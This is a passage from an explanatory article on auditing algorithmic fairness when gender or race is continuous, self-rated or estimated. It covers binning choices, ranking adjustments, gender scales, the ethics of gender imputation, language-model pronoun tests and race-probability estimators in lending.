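An auditor who divides the scale into groups also chooses in advance which patterns count, by choosing where to put the cuts. Each group corresponds to a basis function that equals 1 inside an interval and 0 outside, and the best fit assigns each group its average outcome. Suppose 1,000 applicants are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank approves 20% of those between 0.4 and 0.6 and 60% of everyone else.

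| Number of equal bins | Positive rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52%, 52% | 0 points |
| 3 | 60%, 36%, 60% | 24 points |
| 4 | 60%, 44%, 44%, 60% | 16 points |
| 5 | 60%, 60%, 20%, 60%, 60% | 40 points |

Two bins hide the dip completely. Four bins make it look smaller than three bins do, because the cut at 0.5 splits the dip and groups each half with applicants the bank treats well.

Giuliani and Lombardi warn that people can manipulate bins maliciously. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) describes a search for cuts that give every bin the same proportions of different groups, so that dividing an attribute into bins before sharing a dataset does not magnify bias. But a bank could easily run a similar search for cuts with equal approval rates, choose the cut at 0.5, and report perfect parity.

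An early experiment suggests that splitting an attribute at a single threshold can be a poor choice even for fairness at that threshold. *Fair Forests* (2017) trained decision trees on two datasets, German and Health, to be fair with respect to either numeric age or age split at a threshold. The trees trained with numeric age did better on the fairness measures, even though the measure of discrimination used the same threshold as the other trees. Accuracy differed by only 0.003. The two approaches did equally well for random forests. *Fair Forests* concludes that using numeric age makes a tree fairer at every possible threshold, but results at one threshold per dataset cannot establish that.

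Soft bins remove the sharp boundaries. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the positive rate at a degree t is a weighted average over people with similar degrees,

rate(t) = Σ w(|Sᵢ − t|) × fᵢ / Σ w(|Sᵢ − t|),

where the weight w shrinks with distance from t. For example, let it fall in a straight line from 1 at t to 0 at a distance of 0.2. For t = 0.5, an applicant at 0.41 has a weight of 0.55 and one at 0.39 has a weight of 0.45. A hard cut at 0.4 would put these two nearly identical applicants in different groups. Each applicant also counts towards the rates at several degrees, so someone at 0.5 contributes equally to the rates at 0.4 and 0.6.

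For smooth trends, the expected squared error of Jiang and colleagues' disparity measure shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3) with hard bins and N^(−4/5) with soft ones, where N is the number of people. Reducing the error to a tenth requires about 32 times as many people with hard bins and about 18 times with soft ones. But soft bins blur sudden changes. With the weights above, a quarter of the weight at t = 0.5 lies outside the dip, so the estimated rate is 30% when the true rate is 20%.

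### Letting the disparities set the cuts

Shilova and colleagues ask the auditor to declare only the number of groups. The data then determine the cuts, which are those that maximise

Σ (share of people in the group) × (group's rate − overall rate)².

This is DPVar with groups instead of individual degrees. For two groups, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared gap between their rates, so the search favours a large gap but does not single out a few people with an extreme rate.

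Their program, FairGroups, lays a fine grid over the scale, calculates the rate for every possible interval, and tries every combination of cuts. With 100 grid intervals and six groups, there are about 72 million combinations. In the example above, when asked for three groups, the program cuts at 0.4 and 0.6, which isolates the dip. Two groups can't isolate it, because each group has to be one continuous stretch of the scale. The best single cut, at 0.4 or 0.6, gives rates of 47% and 60%.

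A faster version groups the grid intervals by their rates alone. With two groups, it would combine both ends of the scale and compare them with the middle, which is the most useful comparison when the rate dips there. But Shilova and colleagues want continuous groups, so they recommend this version only where the rate consistently rises or falls along the scale.

They tested both versions on 84,602 photographs of women from the celebrity face collection CelebA. An image classifier predicted the label "attractive", and proprietary software estimated skin tone. They chose this label only for illustration, because its bias is well known. The positive rate fell as skin became darker. With six groups, the quantity in the formula was 0.078 for the Fitzpatrick classes and 0.092 for FairGroups.

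Cuts chosen from the outcomes can fit chance patterns, so it matters whether they still work on other data. Shilova and colleagues applied the CelebA cuts to 26,906 photographs from another collection, FFHQ. The quantity was 0.090, close to the 0.093 from cuts that FairGroups fitted to FFHQ itself. This is good evidence that the cuts reflect how the classifier behaves, but it does not show that they would suit another classifier, because the predictions for both collections came from the same trained models.

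The search made a larger difference for skin described by both lightness and hue. The usual division into four groups showed one disadvantaged group, and FairGroups found two. The second had a positive rate about 20 points below the overall rate, while the group from the usual division in the same part of the colour space had shown almost no disadvantage.

Shilova and colleagues also used the groups to correct the classifier, by shifting each group's scores towards a common distribution.

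| Groups used in the correction | Accuracy | Maximal correlation with skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick classes | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| Faster version | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

Better cuts therefore removed much more of the dependence with almost the same loss of accuracy. The correction works only if the organisation knows each person's skin tone when it makes the decision.

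### Using only the order

For rankings, an auditor can declare that only the overall direction matters. Ferrara and colleagues' score, based on Kendall's rank correlation, is perfect if, across all pairs of people, the older person ranks higher as often as lower. To reach a required score, their Fair Bubble Sort procedure starts from the original ranking and repeatedly swaps two neighbours. If the older person ranks higher in too many pairs, each swap puts a younger person ahead of the older person who was directly above them and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged.

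Suppose four applicants aged 50, 40, 30 and 20 have test scores of 90, 80, 79 and 60. At each step, Fair Bubble Sort can choose the permitted swap with the smallest difference in test scores.

| Swap | Ages from first to last place | Pairs with the older person higher | Pairs with the younger person higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50, 40, 30, 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 40 and 30 | 50, 30, 40, 20 | 5 | 1 |
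| 50 and 30 | 30, 50, 40, 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 and 40 | 30, 40, 50, 20 | 3 | 3 |

The final ranking has a perfect score, although the youngest applicant is still last.

Any ranking with a perfect score reverses at least three pairs, because each swap reduces the difference between the two counts by at most 2, and neighbour swaps can produce any ranking but need at least one swap for each pair they reverse. Fair Bubble Sort also never gets stuck, because if no older person stood directly above a younger one, the whole list would run from youngest to oldest and the imbalance would be in the other direction. Ferrara and colleagues use this argument to prove that the procedure always finds a closest acceptable ranking when all reversed pairs count equally.

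If the penalty for reversing two people grows with the difference in their test scores, always choosing the swap with the smallest penalty does not necessarily minimize the total penalty. Ferrara and colleagues checked every possible ranking in almost 700,000 small cases and found that the procedure's total penalty was at most 1.46 times the minimum. They conjecture that it is always less than twice the minimum.

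The experiments compared Fair Bubble Sort with methods that divide the attribute into two to ten bins. The four datasets cover defendants ranked by predicted risk (by age), credit applicants (also by age), law students (by university grades) and American communities (by poverty rate). For any given fairness score, Fair Bubble Sort stayed closer to the original ranking than the binned methods did in all four. The comparison favours it, because it is designed to balance fairness against closeness to the original ranking, whereas two of the binned methods are designed to represent each group among the top places.

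On the three datasets whose original rankings were far from fair, they also found that requiring a higher score reduced distance correlation and the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion, both of which can detect dependence of any shape. This suggests that much of the dependence in those rankings probably ran in one direction.

Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss other patterns. In their example, people with middle values are at the top and bottom of the ranking, and people with the highest and lowest values are in between. The order 40, 70, 20, 50, for example, gets a perfect score. They accept this limitation in exchange for an exact algorithm. The proof above would not apply to distance correlation, because the effect of a swap on that measure depends on the whole ranking.

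An auditor can partly fill this gap by also applying the score to how far each person's degree is from the midpoint. If the bank ranked men and women in an even mix and put all 100 non-binary applicants last, the score would be 1 for S but 0.82 for this distance. But Fair Bubble Sort can enforce only one of the two, because it handles a single attribute.

Polynomials can replace discrete levels in rankings too. In *Long-Term Fairness Strategies in Ranking with Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, Giuliani, Misino and colleagues rank students in the Canary Islands by mathematical proficiency to identify those at risk of dropping out. The sensitive attribute is a continuous index of socioeconomic status. One version of their method divides the index into four levels and reduces students' scores by a different proportion at each level. The other multiplies each score by a polynomial in the index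 that is positive everywhere and averages 1 over the scale, so students with nearly the same status get nearly the same adjustment. Both versions measure disparity with GeDI, so the auditor can include patterns that change direction.

### What goes untested

Each of these methods leaves some patterns untested, but in return it can detect smaller disparities in the patterns it tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are in the middle of the scale and the overall positive rate is 56%. If the auditor declares one comparison, between the middle and everyone else, a gap of about 10 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If this is one of 100 comparisons and the auditor applies the standard correction for multiple comparisons, the gap has to be about 18 points. A bank with a 15-point gap would typically fail the first audit and pass the second.

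A declared list is also easier to dispute than the settings of a neural network. Someone who thinks the auditor should have looked at people in the middle of the scale can see that the list contains only S. But this helps only if the right people can object in time. A bank that writes its own list can leave out the pattern it expects to fail. Ferrara and colleagues say that the people affected should help choose the sensitive attribute, and the same reasoning applies to the choice of patterns.

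An auditor who doesn't know which comparison to declare can split the data in half. The auditor uses a flexible method, such as FairGroups or maximal correlation, to search one half for a suspicious pattern, then declares that pattern and tests it on the other half. With 500 applicants left for the test, 50 of them in the middle, the test could distinguish a gap of about 14.5 points from chance. This is less sensitive than declaring the right comparison from the start but more sensitive than making 100 comparisons on all the data, provided the search finds the right pattern.

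## The case against placing people on a gender scale

Covariance, maximal correlation and lists of basis functions all require a number for each person's gender. Critics of gender scales object to assigning that number because a single line from man to woman has a midpoint but no separate places for someone who is neither, someone who is both and someone whose gender changes over time. No fairness measure can distinguish these people if the data doesn't record the differences between them.

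Suppose 400 men, 400 women, 100 people who are both and 100 people who are neither apply to a bank for a loan. On a single scale of woman-ness, men score 0, women score 1, and people who are both or neither score 0.5. The bank approves 60% of the men, 60% of the women, 90% of the people who are both and 30% of the people who are neither. The approval rate is then 60% at every score. The decision is independent of the score, so even the maximal correlation between them is zero, although people who are neither are half as likely to get a loan as men or women.

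### One line or two scales

A common remedy is to record femininity (F) and masculinity (M) separately, each from 0 to 1. In the table, Bank A is the bank just described, and Bank B approves only 20% of people who are both feminine and masculine or neither.

| Applicants | F and M | Place on a single line | Rate at Bank A | Rate at Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 women | 1 and 0 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
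| 400 men | 0 and 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 who are both | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 20% |
| 100 who are neither | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone | | | 60% | 52% |
| Weighted by F | | | 66% | 52% |
| Weighted by M | | | 66% | 52% |

At Bank A, both weighted rates exceed the overall rate, which shows a disparity that the single scale missed. At Bank B, they equal the overall rate, so a linear measure misses the disparity even with two scales. The auditor can fix this by adding the columns F × M, which picks out people who are both, and (1 − F) × (1 − M), which picks out people who are neither. The rate weighted by either column is 20%. Someone who records 0.5 on both scales would count for a quarter in each column.

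Psychologists have for decades measured masculinity and femininity on two separate scales. In the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, described in *Breaking Away From the Male Stereotype of a Specialist*, people rate how well traits such as "assertive" and "gentle" fit them. People who score high on both scales are classed as androgynous, and people who score low on both as undifferentiated. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Request for Articles* on gender inequality repeats a common criticism that such inventories impose a definition of femininity and rely on stereotypes to assign scores.

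In *Scaling Up*, Magliozzi, Saperstein and Westbrook (2016) let people decide what "feminine" and "masculine" mean. In November 2014 they asked 1,500 American adults how feminine and how masculine they saw themselves, on separate scales from "not at all" to "very", and how most other people would see them. Fewer than a quarter saw themselves as "very" on one scale and "not at all" on the other. 7% gave the same answer on both scales, and 4% were males who felt more feminine than masculine or females who felt more masculine than feminine.

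A single scale from feminine to masculine would lose much of the information in separate ratings of femininity and masculinity. If both ratings run from 0 to 6, a woman who rates herself 6 for femininity and 3 for masculinity gives a different answer from a woman who rates herself 3 and 0. An analyst who places people by the difference between their ratings would put both women in the same position. Everyone who gave equal ratings would be at the midpoint, whether they answered 0, 3 or 6 twice. The Pew Research Center's scale groups these people together by design.

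### Ratings and identities

As in the Pew survey, most people in the middle of a gender scale are women and men. *Smoking Cessation Among Gender Minority Populations, Cis-women, and Cis-men* reports a Dutch survey that used a single masculine-to-feminine scale. Of 1,787 respondents, 203 scored around the midpoint, but only 10 in the whole sample identified as nonbinary, genderqueer, intersex or a sex or gender not listed, so at least 95% of those 203 were women or men.

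Asking people whether they feel like both a man and a woman, or like neither, does not distinguish non-binary people from cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. *An Exploration of the Relations Between Self-Reported Gender Identity and Sexual Orientation* reports that, in an online sample of cisgender people, 38% said they felt like both and 35% like neither.

Another questionnaire, the Gender Self-Report, places people between 0 and 1 on a female–male continuum and gives them a second score for nonbinary gender diversity, as *The Role of Self-Concept Clarity in the Relations Between Disordered Eating* explains. One item for the second score is "Having a gender neutral name feels or would feel right for me." Someone who is neither a woman nor a man can thus score high on nonbinary gender diversity, rather than being represented only by a middling score on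 the female–male continuum. But the questionnaire still treats gender as a matter of degree, and some people do not experience it that way.

Others decline to answer. In *An Adaptation of Gradational Gender Scales in a Japanese Sample*, Pao and Uchikoshi (2026) gave both pairs of scales to younger adults in Japan. In the first round, about 22% of men skipped the question about their femininity, and about 22% of women skipped the one about their masculinity. Older respondents skipped these questions more often. On the scale that matched their gender, respondents most often chose the midpoint, 3, whereas the median for people of similar age in the United States and Europe was generally 5 or 6.

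Counting skipped answers as "not at all" lowers the median masculinity rating of the Japanese women from 3 to 0. Pao and Uchikoshi suggest that the translation and the lack of a prompt about missed questions may each explain part of the difference from other countries. Some respondents also gave a different rating four months later, although the most common result was no change. An auditor who used such ratings as degrees would get results that depended on the survey's wording, software and date.

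### Degrees that others assign

In all these surveys, people at least chose their own numbers. The formula of Buyl and colleagues works the same way whether the numbers are self-ratings or guesses from another company's classifier, but critics of gender prediction think the source of the number matters morally.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, distinguish legitimacy from validity in algorithms that guess gender. Legitimacy concerns whether a guess deserves any authority over the person, and they consider a guess illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. Validity concerns whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. An illegitimate guess can still contribute to a valid measurement.

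They give three reasons why every gender prediction is illegitimate to some extent:

- Guessing can misgender people, and even a correct guess presupposes that others can read a person's gender from the outside.
- It reinforces norms about how women and men look or what their names are. People can challenge each other's expectations in conversation, but an algorithm's standard stays fixed until its developer changes it.
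- The available labels often leave out non-binary people or combine very different identities in one category.

Dong and Wang accept that describing someone's appearance as "more masculine" claims less than calling them a man, but still consider it presumptuous. They do not want to forbid every such guess. They compare guessing to restricting someone's rights, which needs a justification and should go no further than its purpose requires.

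### Two kinds of sexism

The argument for validity starts from the trans writer Julia Serano's distinction between two kinds of sexism. Traditional sexism targets women and femininity, while oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms and includes hostility to trans and non-binary people. The two can combine, as when someone despises a trans woman both for being trans and for being feminine.

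Traditional sexism often depends on how others perceive a person. A man who harasses women may harass a non-binary person he takes for a woman, and a recruiter who reads only a résumé may react to the gender the name suggests. To detect such discrimination, an auditor needs to know what gender the recruiter perceived, so the person's actual identity can be the wrong variable. Dong and Wang illustrate this with four combinations of data and purpose.

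| Gender data | Used to measure wage differences | Used to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported identity | Legitimate and valid | Legitimate but invalid |
| Perceived gender, imputed from online photos | Illegitimate and invalid | Illegitimate but valid |

Photos give a valid measure of recruiters' discrimination only if the algorithm's output roughly matches how recruiters perceive people. Dong and Wang argue from concepts and examples and do not test this condition. They recommend comparing the results with self-reported data where available.

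Dong and Wang conclude that imputed gender can validly measure traditional sexism but cannot capture the harms of oppositional sexism. An algorithm that sorts everyone into women and men will not detect a bank's refusal of non-binary applicants. A score of 0.5 from such an algorithm may only mean that the name or photo is ambiguous. However, they accept that an algorithm that recognised visible nonconformity could measure some discrimination against people who look unconventional. It could not identify people who suffer discrimination only after they state their identity.

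### When imputing gender might be justified

Dong and Wang would accept imputation only if it brings benefits that no other reasonable method can. An organisation that can link its records to self-reported data should do that instead. An audit that finds a disparity but leads to no action may not count as a benefit.

The estimate should also have a narrow meaning, such as "perceived gender based on a résumé". To train a model for this estimate, researchers could ask recruiters what gender they perceive from real résumés. A model trained on the sex recorded at birth would estimate something different. Context also matters, because Spanish speakers read "Juan" as a man's name, while the same letters can spell a common feminine character in Chinese. Dong and Wang advise against using facial measurements, which confuse gender with sex, and prefer features that people can choose, such as clothing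 and hairstyle. Auditors should report only aggregate disparities, and calculate them from the model's continuous scores instead of rounding each person's score to a category.

Three case studies show how much the judgement depends on the application. The first concerns image generators, which often depict doctors as men and nurses as women. The people in these pictures do not exist, so their only gender is the one viewers perceive, and nobody can misgender them. This is the easiest case to defend, although labelling the pictures still reinforces stereotypes about how women and men look.

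The second case is measuring how long women and men appear on screen in films. The software labels real actors, often from their faces alone, while audiences also hear voices and dialogue. One study added the label "androgynous", but used it when several genders were on screen or the software was uncertain. Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and consulting their biographies or the descriptions of their characters would probably be more valid, though face recognition raises ethical problems.

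The third case, guessing gender from names, is common in studies of academic authorship. Dong and Wang find nothing that makes it substantially more legitimate when the names belong to real people, who cannot contest the result. It can still be valid for the limited purpose of measuring how people react to written names. A recruiter who takes a woman called Alex for a man might deny her an interview or offer her one for that reason, and her own description of her gender would not explain either decision.

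### Letting people describe themselves

If the aim is to find out how a bank treats non-binary people, the simplest alternative is to let applicants choose from categories. *Measuring the Growth of Gender-Inclusive Surveys Around the World* reports that Australia's 2021 census included a non-binary option and that an official Mexican survey offered "both male and female", "neither male nor female" and "another gender". With the Mexican categories, the rates of 90% and 30% at Bank A would be visible immediately, and nobody would have to decide where on a line these applicants belong.

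Categories also depend on wording. Holtzman and Saperstein (2026), in *Formatting the two-step gender measure*, tested a method that asks for the sex recorded at birth and then for current gender, with space for people to write in their own term. They recommend "woman" and "man" for the second question instead of "female" and "male". An American survey replaced "woman" and "man" with "female" and "male" between 2018 and 2020. Among people who changed their answers, more than a third moved from woman or man to "none of these". Some may have come to identify as non-binary, but others may have disliked the new words. An auditor who assumed everyone in that category was non-binary could therefore be wrong.

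Holtzman and Saperstein warn that asking about sex at birth can be intrusive where confidentiality is uncertain, as in a workplace. In such cases, they suggest asking only for current gender, possibly with a question about being transgender. This would often be enough for a loan audit.

Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, propose a compromise for software that guesses gender from faces. They cite tests in which four commercial services correctly labelled an average of 98% of women but only 71% of trans men. None of the services had a label for non-binary people. Quaresmini and Zanotti's own program shows its guess and gives the person five seconds to replace it with "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and the person's answer is final.

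The proposal lets people override the program's guess only if they respond within five seconds and use one of three labels. Otherwise the program confirms its guess, even if someone has typed another word, such as "genderfluid", although developers could extend the list. The program's training data contain only women and men, so at first every non-binary user has to correct it. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that placing this burden on marginalised people may be unjust, and that some people reject every available label.

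They also consider the obvious objection that the software could just ask people their gender. They concede that their method makes recognition slower and less automatic, but argue that fairness justifies this. That argument supports letting people correct the software's guess, but it doesn't explain why the software should guess first, since a guess adds little if the person has to check it anyway. One practical benefit would be better training data from users who consent to share their corrections.

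Quaresmini and Zanotti would not allow such software to determine access to a service or benefit. This also answers the worry that a man might call himself a woman to get a cheaper ticket, since the label would not affect the price. A bank could therefore use corrected labels to audit its loans, but not to decide who gets one.

### Testing the system directly

An auditor can sometimes avoid recording anyone's gender by changing the input to a system and observing the effect. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) does this for language models with 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, such as "xe" and "ze", which some people use instead. The index is the average of seven scores between 0 and 1, multiplied by 100. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among 22 models.

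| What the test examines | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model continues a text with the pronouns it was given | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Whether changing the pronoun leaves the sentiment unchanged | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Whether changing the pronoun leaves the toxicity unchanged | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Whether changing the pronoun leaves the meaning similar | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| How evenly the model chooses pronouns for people with stereotyped traits | 0.12 | 0.72 |
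| How evenly it chooses pronouns for people in various occupations | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Whether it solves mathematics problems equally well with every pronoun | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The overall index ranged from 49 for Vicuna to 73 for GPT-4o. Large models usually kept "he" and "she" in more than 90% of cases, but even the best rarely exceeded 50% for the hardest neopronouns. No model used a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. In one test of sentiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro continued a sentence about a police officer's notes by calling the notes detailed and accurate when the subject was "he", but skewed and inaccurate when the subject was "co". Shan and colleagues found many such differences, but they did not consistently favour one set of pronouns.

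These tests have no use for a line between woman and man, because the 11 sets have no order. But the scores need careful reading. The tests of pronoun recognition and mathematics both use

score = 1 / (1 + standard deviation of the accuracies / average accuracy).

A model that kept each set of pronouns in only 10% of cases would have a standard deviation of zero and therefore a perfect score. The tests of traits and occupations compare the model's choices with equal use of all the pronouns considered, so a model that used only "he" and "she", equally often, would score about 0.6. But fairness may not require a model to use "thon" as often as "she" when it has no information about the person.

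The average can therefore give weak models high scores. GPT-2, which was the worst at keeping the pronouns it was given, had the second-highest scores for both traits and occupations. The separate scores are more informative than the index. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, so neither the scores nor the index describes current systems. The method is also limited to what the tester can vary. A lender whose software never reads a pronoun would pass every test of this kind, even if its non-binary applicants fared worse than others.

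### What goes unmeasured without a record

Someone has to record or estimate real applicants' gender to learn what happens to them. Dong and Wang point out that the harm of estimating it has to be weighed against the harm of undetected discrimination. In 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race to find disparities in car loans. Opponents who wanted to limit the bureau's powers attacked the method as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang fear that rejecting all such estimates would help these opponents.

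Missing data also limit researchers who reject the gender binary. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) audits how search engines and databases present German professors. It defines gender as fluid and non-binary, but the available data allowed a comparison of only women and men.

Asking people directly about their gender leaves some categories with few people. In Holtzman and Saperstein's general sample of 1,491 adults, 13 people chose "transgender" and 15 wrote in a different term. If a bank approved 60% of a group of 15, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points in either direction. To reduce it to 5 points, an auditor would need about 370 people from the group. If the group made up 1% of applicants, that would require about 37,000 applications, or about nine years of records for a bank that receives 4,000 a year.

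Small categories also threaten privacy. If a department has one non-binary employee, publishing the average pay of non-binary staff reveals that person's salary. The organisers of the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American survey, released the femininity and masculinity ratings but held back the answers on current gender identity for a disclosure review. Politics may also limit what federally funded researchers in the United States can record or report, because an executive order of January 2025 requires the federal government to recognise only two sexes.

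Scales avoid part of the sample-size problem because everyone has a rating. The General Social Survey put its femininity and masculinity questions to about 2,100 people, and the Russell Sage Foundation recommends these questions for studying differences among women and among men. An auditor could use the questions about how most people see the respondent to study perceived gender without guessing it from a photo. But the larger sample doesn't help auditors study non-binary people if, as in the Dutch survey, nearly everyone in the middle of the scale is a woman or a man. Researchers can instead recruit from a narrower population, as Holtzman and Saperstein did. Their second sample, of 2,402 lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender adults, included 120 people who used a different term. A group of that size would reduce the margin of error to about 9 points, but a bank that audits its own decisions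 cannot choose who applies.

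## Whether the number is a probability or a degree

A bank that has not asked applicants about gender may have only estimates, such as a 50% chance that an applicant called Alex is a woman. It could record this as S = 0.5, the same number that a non-binary applicant might choose on a scale of woman-ness. Buyl and colleagues allow both uses, in part because a probability can protect someone's privacy. But whether a linear measure gives the right answer depends largely on whether 0.5 is a probability or a degree.

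### Two readings of the same table

The bank in the earlier example has 450 men, 450 women and 100 applicants at 0.5, and it approves 60% of the men and women and 20% of those at 0.5. If those 100 applicants are 50 women and 50 men with names that suit either gender, and the bank approves 10 of each, then it approves 280 of 500 women and 280 of 500 men. Both rates are 56%, so a covariance of zero correctly indicates that the bank treats women and men equally. If the 100 applicants are non-binary, the covariance is still zero, but it doesn't reflect that their approval rate is 40 percentage points lower than that of men and women.

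Even when gender is binary but hidden, zero covariance does not guarantee that the bank approves women and men at the same rate. If all 20 approved applicants with ambiguous names are women, the bank approves 58% of women and 54% of men, but the covariance is still zero because it is calculated from S, not gender. An auditor therefore needs an assumption about how the decisions relate to applicants' unrecorded gender.

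### When the estimates are exact

Let B = 1 for members of the hidden group and 0 for everyone else. The probabilities S are calibrated if, among people with the same value of S, the share with B = 1 is S. For example, 30% of the people with S = 0.3 would be members.

The weighted estimator is fairret's statistic, E[S × f] / E[S]. The true rate is E[B × f] / E[B], and calibration makes the two denominators equal. Among people with the same S, the average of B × f is S times their positive rate, plus the covariance of B and f among them. Averaging over all values of S gives

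E[B × f] = E[S × f] + E[cov(B, f | S)],

and therefore

weighted rate = true rate − E[cov(B, f | S)] / E[B].

The weighted rate is exact when decisions and membership are, on average, uncorrelated among people with the same probability. This is plausible if the decision maker knows no more than the auditor, as when a recruiter sees only a name. If members do worse than non-members with the same probability, the covariance is negative, so the members' estimated rate is too high and the estimated gap is too small.

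The slope estimator is cov(f, S) / var(S), the steepness of the best-fitting straight line. Let D be the true gap in positive rates between members and non-members. The covariance of f and S has a part that arises within each group and a part that arises between groups, which is D × cov(B, S). Calibration makes cov(B, S) equal to var(S), because the average of B at each value of S is S itself. So

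slope = D + E[cov(f, S | B)] / var(S).

The slope is exact when decisions and S are on average uncorrelated within each group. For example, a woman with a clearly feminine name would have the same chance of a loan as a woman with an ambiguous name. The condition fails if the information used to calculate S affects decisions for reasons other than group membership, for example if S depends on the applicant's address and the bank prefers rich neighbourhoods.

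The slope is cov(f, S) / var(S). The weighted gap, which is the difference between the weighted rates of members and non-members, is cov(f, S) / (p(1 − p)), where p is the average of S. Since var(S) is at most p(1 − p), the weighted gap is never larger in size than the slope, and the two agree only if every probability is 0 or 1.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The advantaged group includes 70 people in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, so an address gives a 0.7 or 0.3 probability of belonging to that group. The table shows the paper's two examples, a lender that considers only neighbourhood and a lender that favours the disadvantaged group among neighbours, along with two more. "Likeliest group" means assigning each person to their more probable group. Gaps are in percentage points.

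| Lender's approval rates | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood 100%, poor 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Advantaged group 70%, disadvantaged 30% | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 40 |
| Rich: advantaged 70%, disadvantaged 80%. Poor: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 |
| Rich: advantaged 80%, disadvantaged 70%. Poor: 30% and 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 | 135 |

The weighted estimator is exact when only the neighbourhood matters, and the slope is exact when only the group matters. A gap of 250 points is impossible, so an auditor who gets that result at least knows that the slope's condition has failed. The true gap lies between the two estimates whenever the two average covariances have the same sign, as in the last row, where both neighbourhood and group favour the advantaged. In the third row they have opposite signs, and both estimates are too high.

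### A dip at 0.5

If decisions depend only on B, the positive rate at each value of S is

S × (members' rate) + (1 − S) × (non-members' rate),

which is a straight line in S. At a bank that approves 60% of women and 60% of men, the rate at 0.5 would have to be 60% as well. A rate of 20% there means that something else about those applicants matters. Their names may be foreign, for example, and the bank may distrust foreign names, or they may be non-binary.

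If an auditor treats a non-binary applicant as a man or woman of unknown sex, and assumes that decisions depend only on that hidden sex, the second explanation is ruled out from the start. The applicant's chance of a loan must then lie between a man's and a woman's. The data can contradict this assumption, but the auditor will notice only by checking approval rates along the scale, not just the slope.

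The fix is to allow three hidden groups and give each person three probabilities, such as 49% for being a woman, 49% for being a man and 2% for being non-binary. A regression on these probabilities can estimate all three groups' rates if decisions depend only on the true group. But the probabilities must vary from person to person. If names and addresses give almost everyone the same 2% chance of being non-binary, the regression cannot estimate non-binary people's rate.

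Self-ratings also fail the calibration requirement. In the Pew survey described earlier, roughly 80% of women but 4% of men placed themselves on the feminine side of the scale. With equal numbers of women and men, about 95% of the people on that side would be women. That share is higher than the group's average rating unless nearly all of them chose the most feminine answer. A self-rating of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean a 70% probability of being a woman. An auditor who has the ratings and wants to compare women with men would do better to ask people whether they are women.

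### Race probabilities in lending

The estimators matter most in practice for race, because American lenders are often not allowed to ask about it. BISG, the surname-and-address method described earlier, supported a $98 million fine against a large car-loan company. Researchers later found that audits using BISG tended to exaggerate disparities. Chen and colleagues traced this to assigning a race to each applicant whose probability of belonging to one group exceeds a threshold, and dropping everyone else.

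They tested the explanation on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race. The public records contain no surnames, so they estimated race from the racial composition of each applicant's neighbourhood. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants because it counted mainly the Black and Hispanic applicants who lived in neighbourhoods where their own group predominates, and these applicants had lower acceptance rates than those living elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 exaggerated the gaps further and increased the share of dropped applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

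The weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues proposed as an alternative, underestimated the gaps instead. The formula predicts this if white applicants do better than their Black and Hispanic neighbours. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) concludes that the estimator must understate the disparity if Black applicants are less likely to get loans than comparable white ones, which makes it least reliable when there is discrimination to find.

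Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, prefer the slope. They regress loan decisions on the probabilities of all groups at once. They prove that this recovers the true approval rates if the probabilities are calibrated and the decisions depend only on race, not on the names and addresses used to estimate it. In simulations that met these conditions, the regression's error shrank towards zero as the sample grew to 50,000, while thresholding and weighting converged to wrong values.

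The condition about addresses is unlikely to hold for loans, since neighbourhoods differ in income and credit history. Fisher and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Pace in which the regression was accurate when a lender's fee depended on race, but clearly biased when it depended on the neighbourhood's median income. They suggest estimating race from surnames alone, which removes the problem with addresses but makes the results less precise.

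On partly synthetic data from 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, the new approach reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. But it also used race probabilities adjusted for income, while the weighted estimator used standard ones, so the improvement is not due to the regression alone.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) offers a less demanding version called BIRDiE. It assumes only that decisions are unrelated to surname among people of the same race who live in the same place, so where people live can also affect decisions. On North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, BIRDiE was substantially more accurate than existing estimators. Applied to American tax records, it showed that Black and Hispanic taxpayers are far less likely than white and Asian taxpayers to claim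 the mortgage interest deduction. Differences in home ownership alone did not explain this gap.

### Tax audits in the United States

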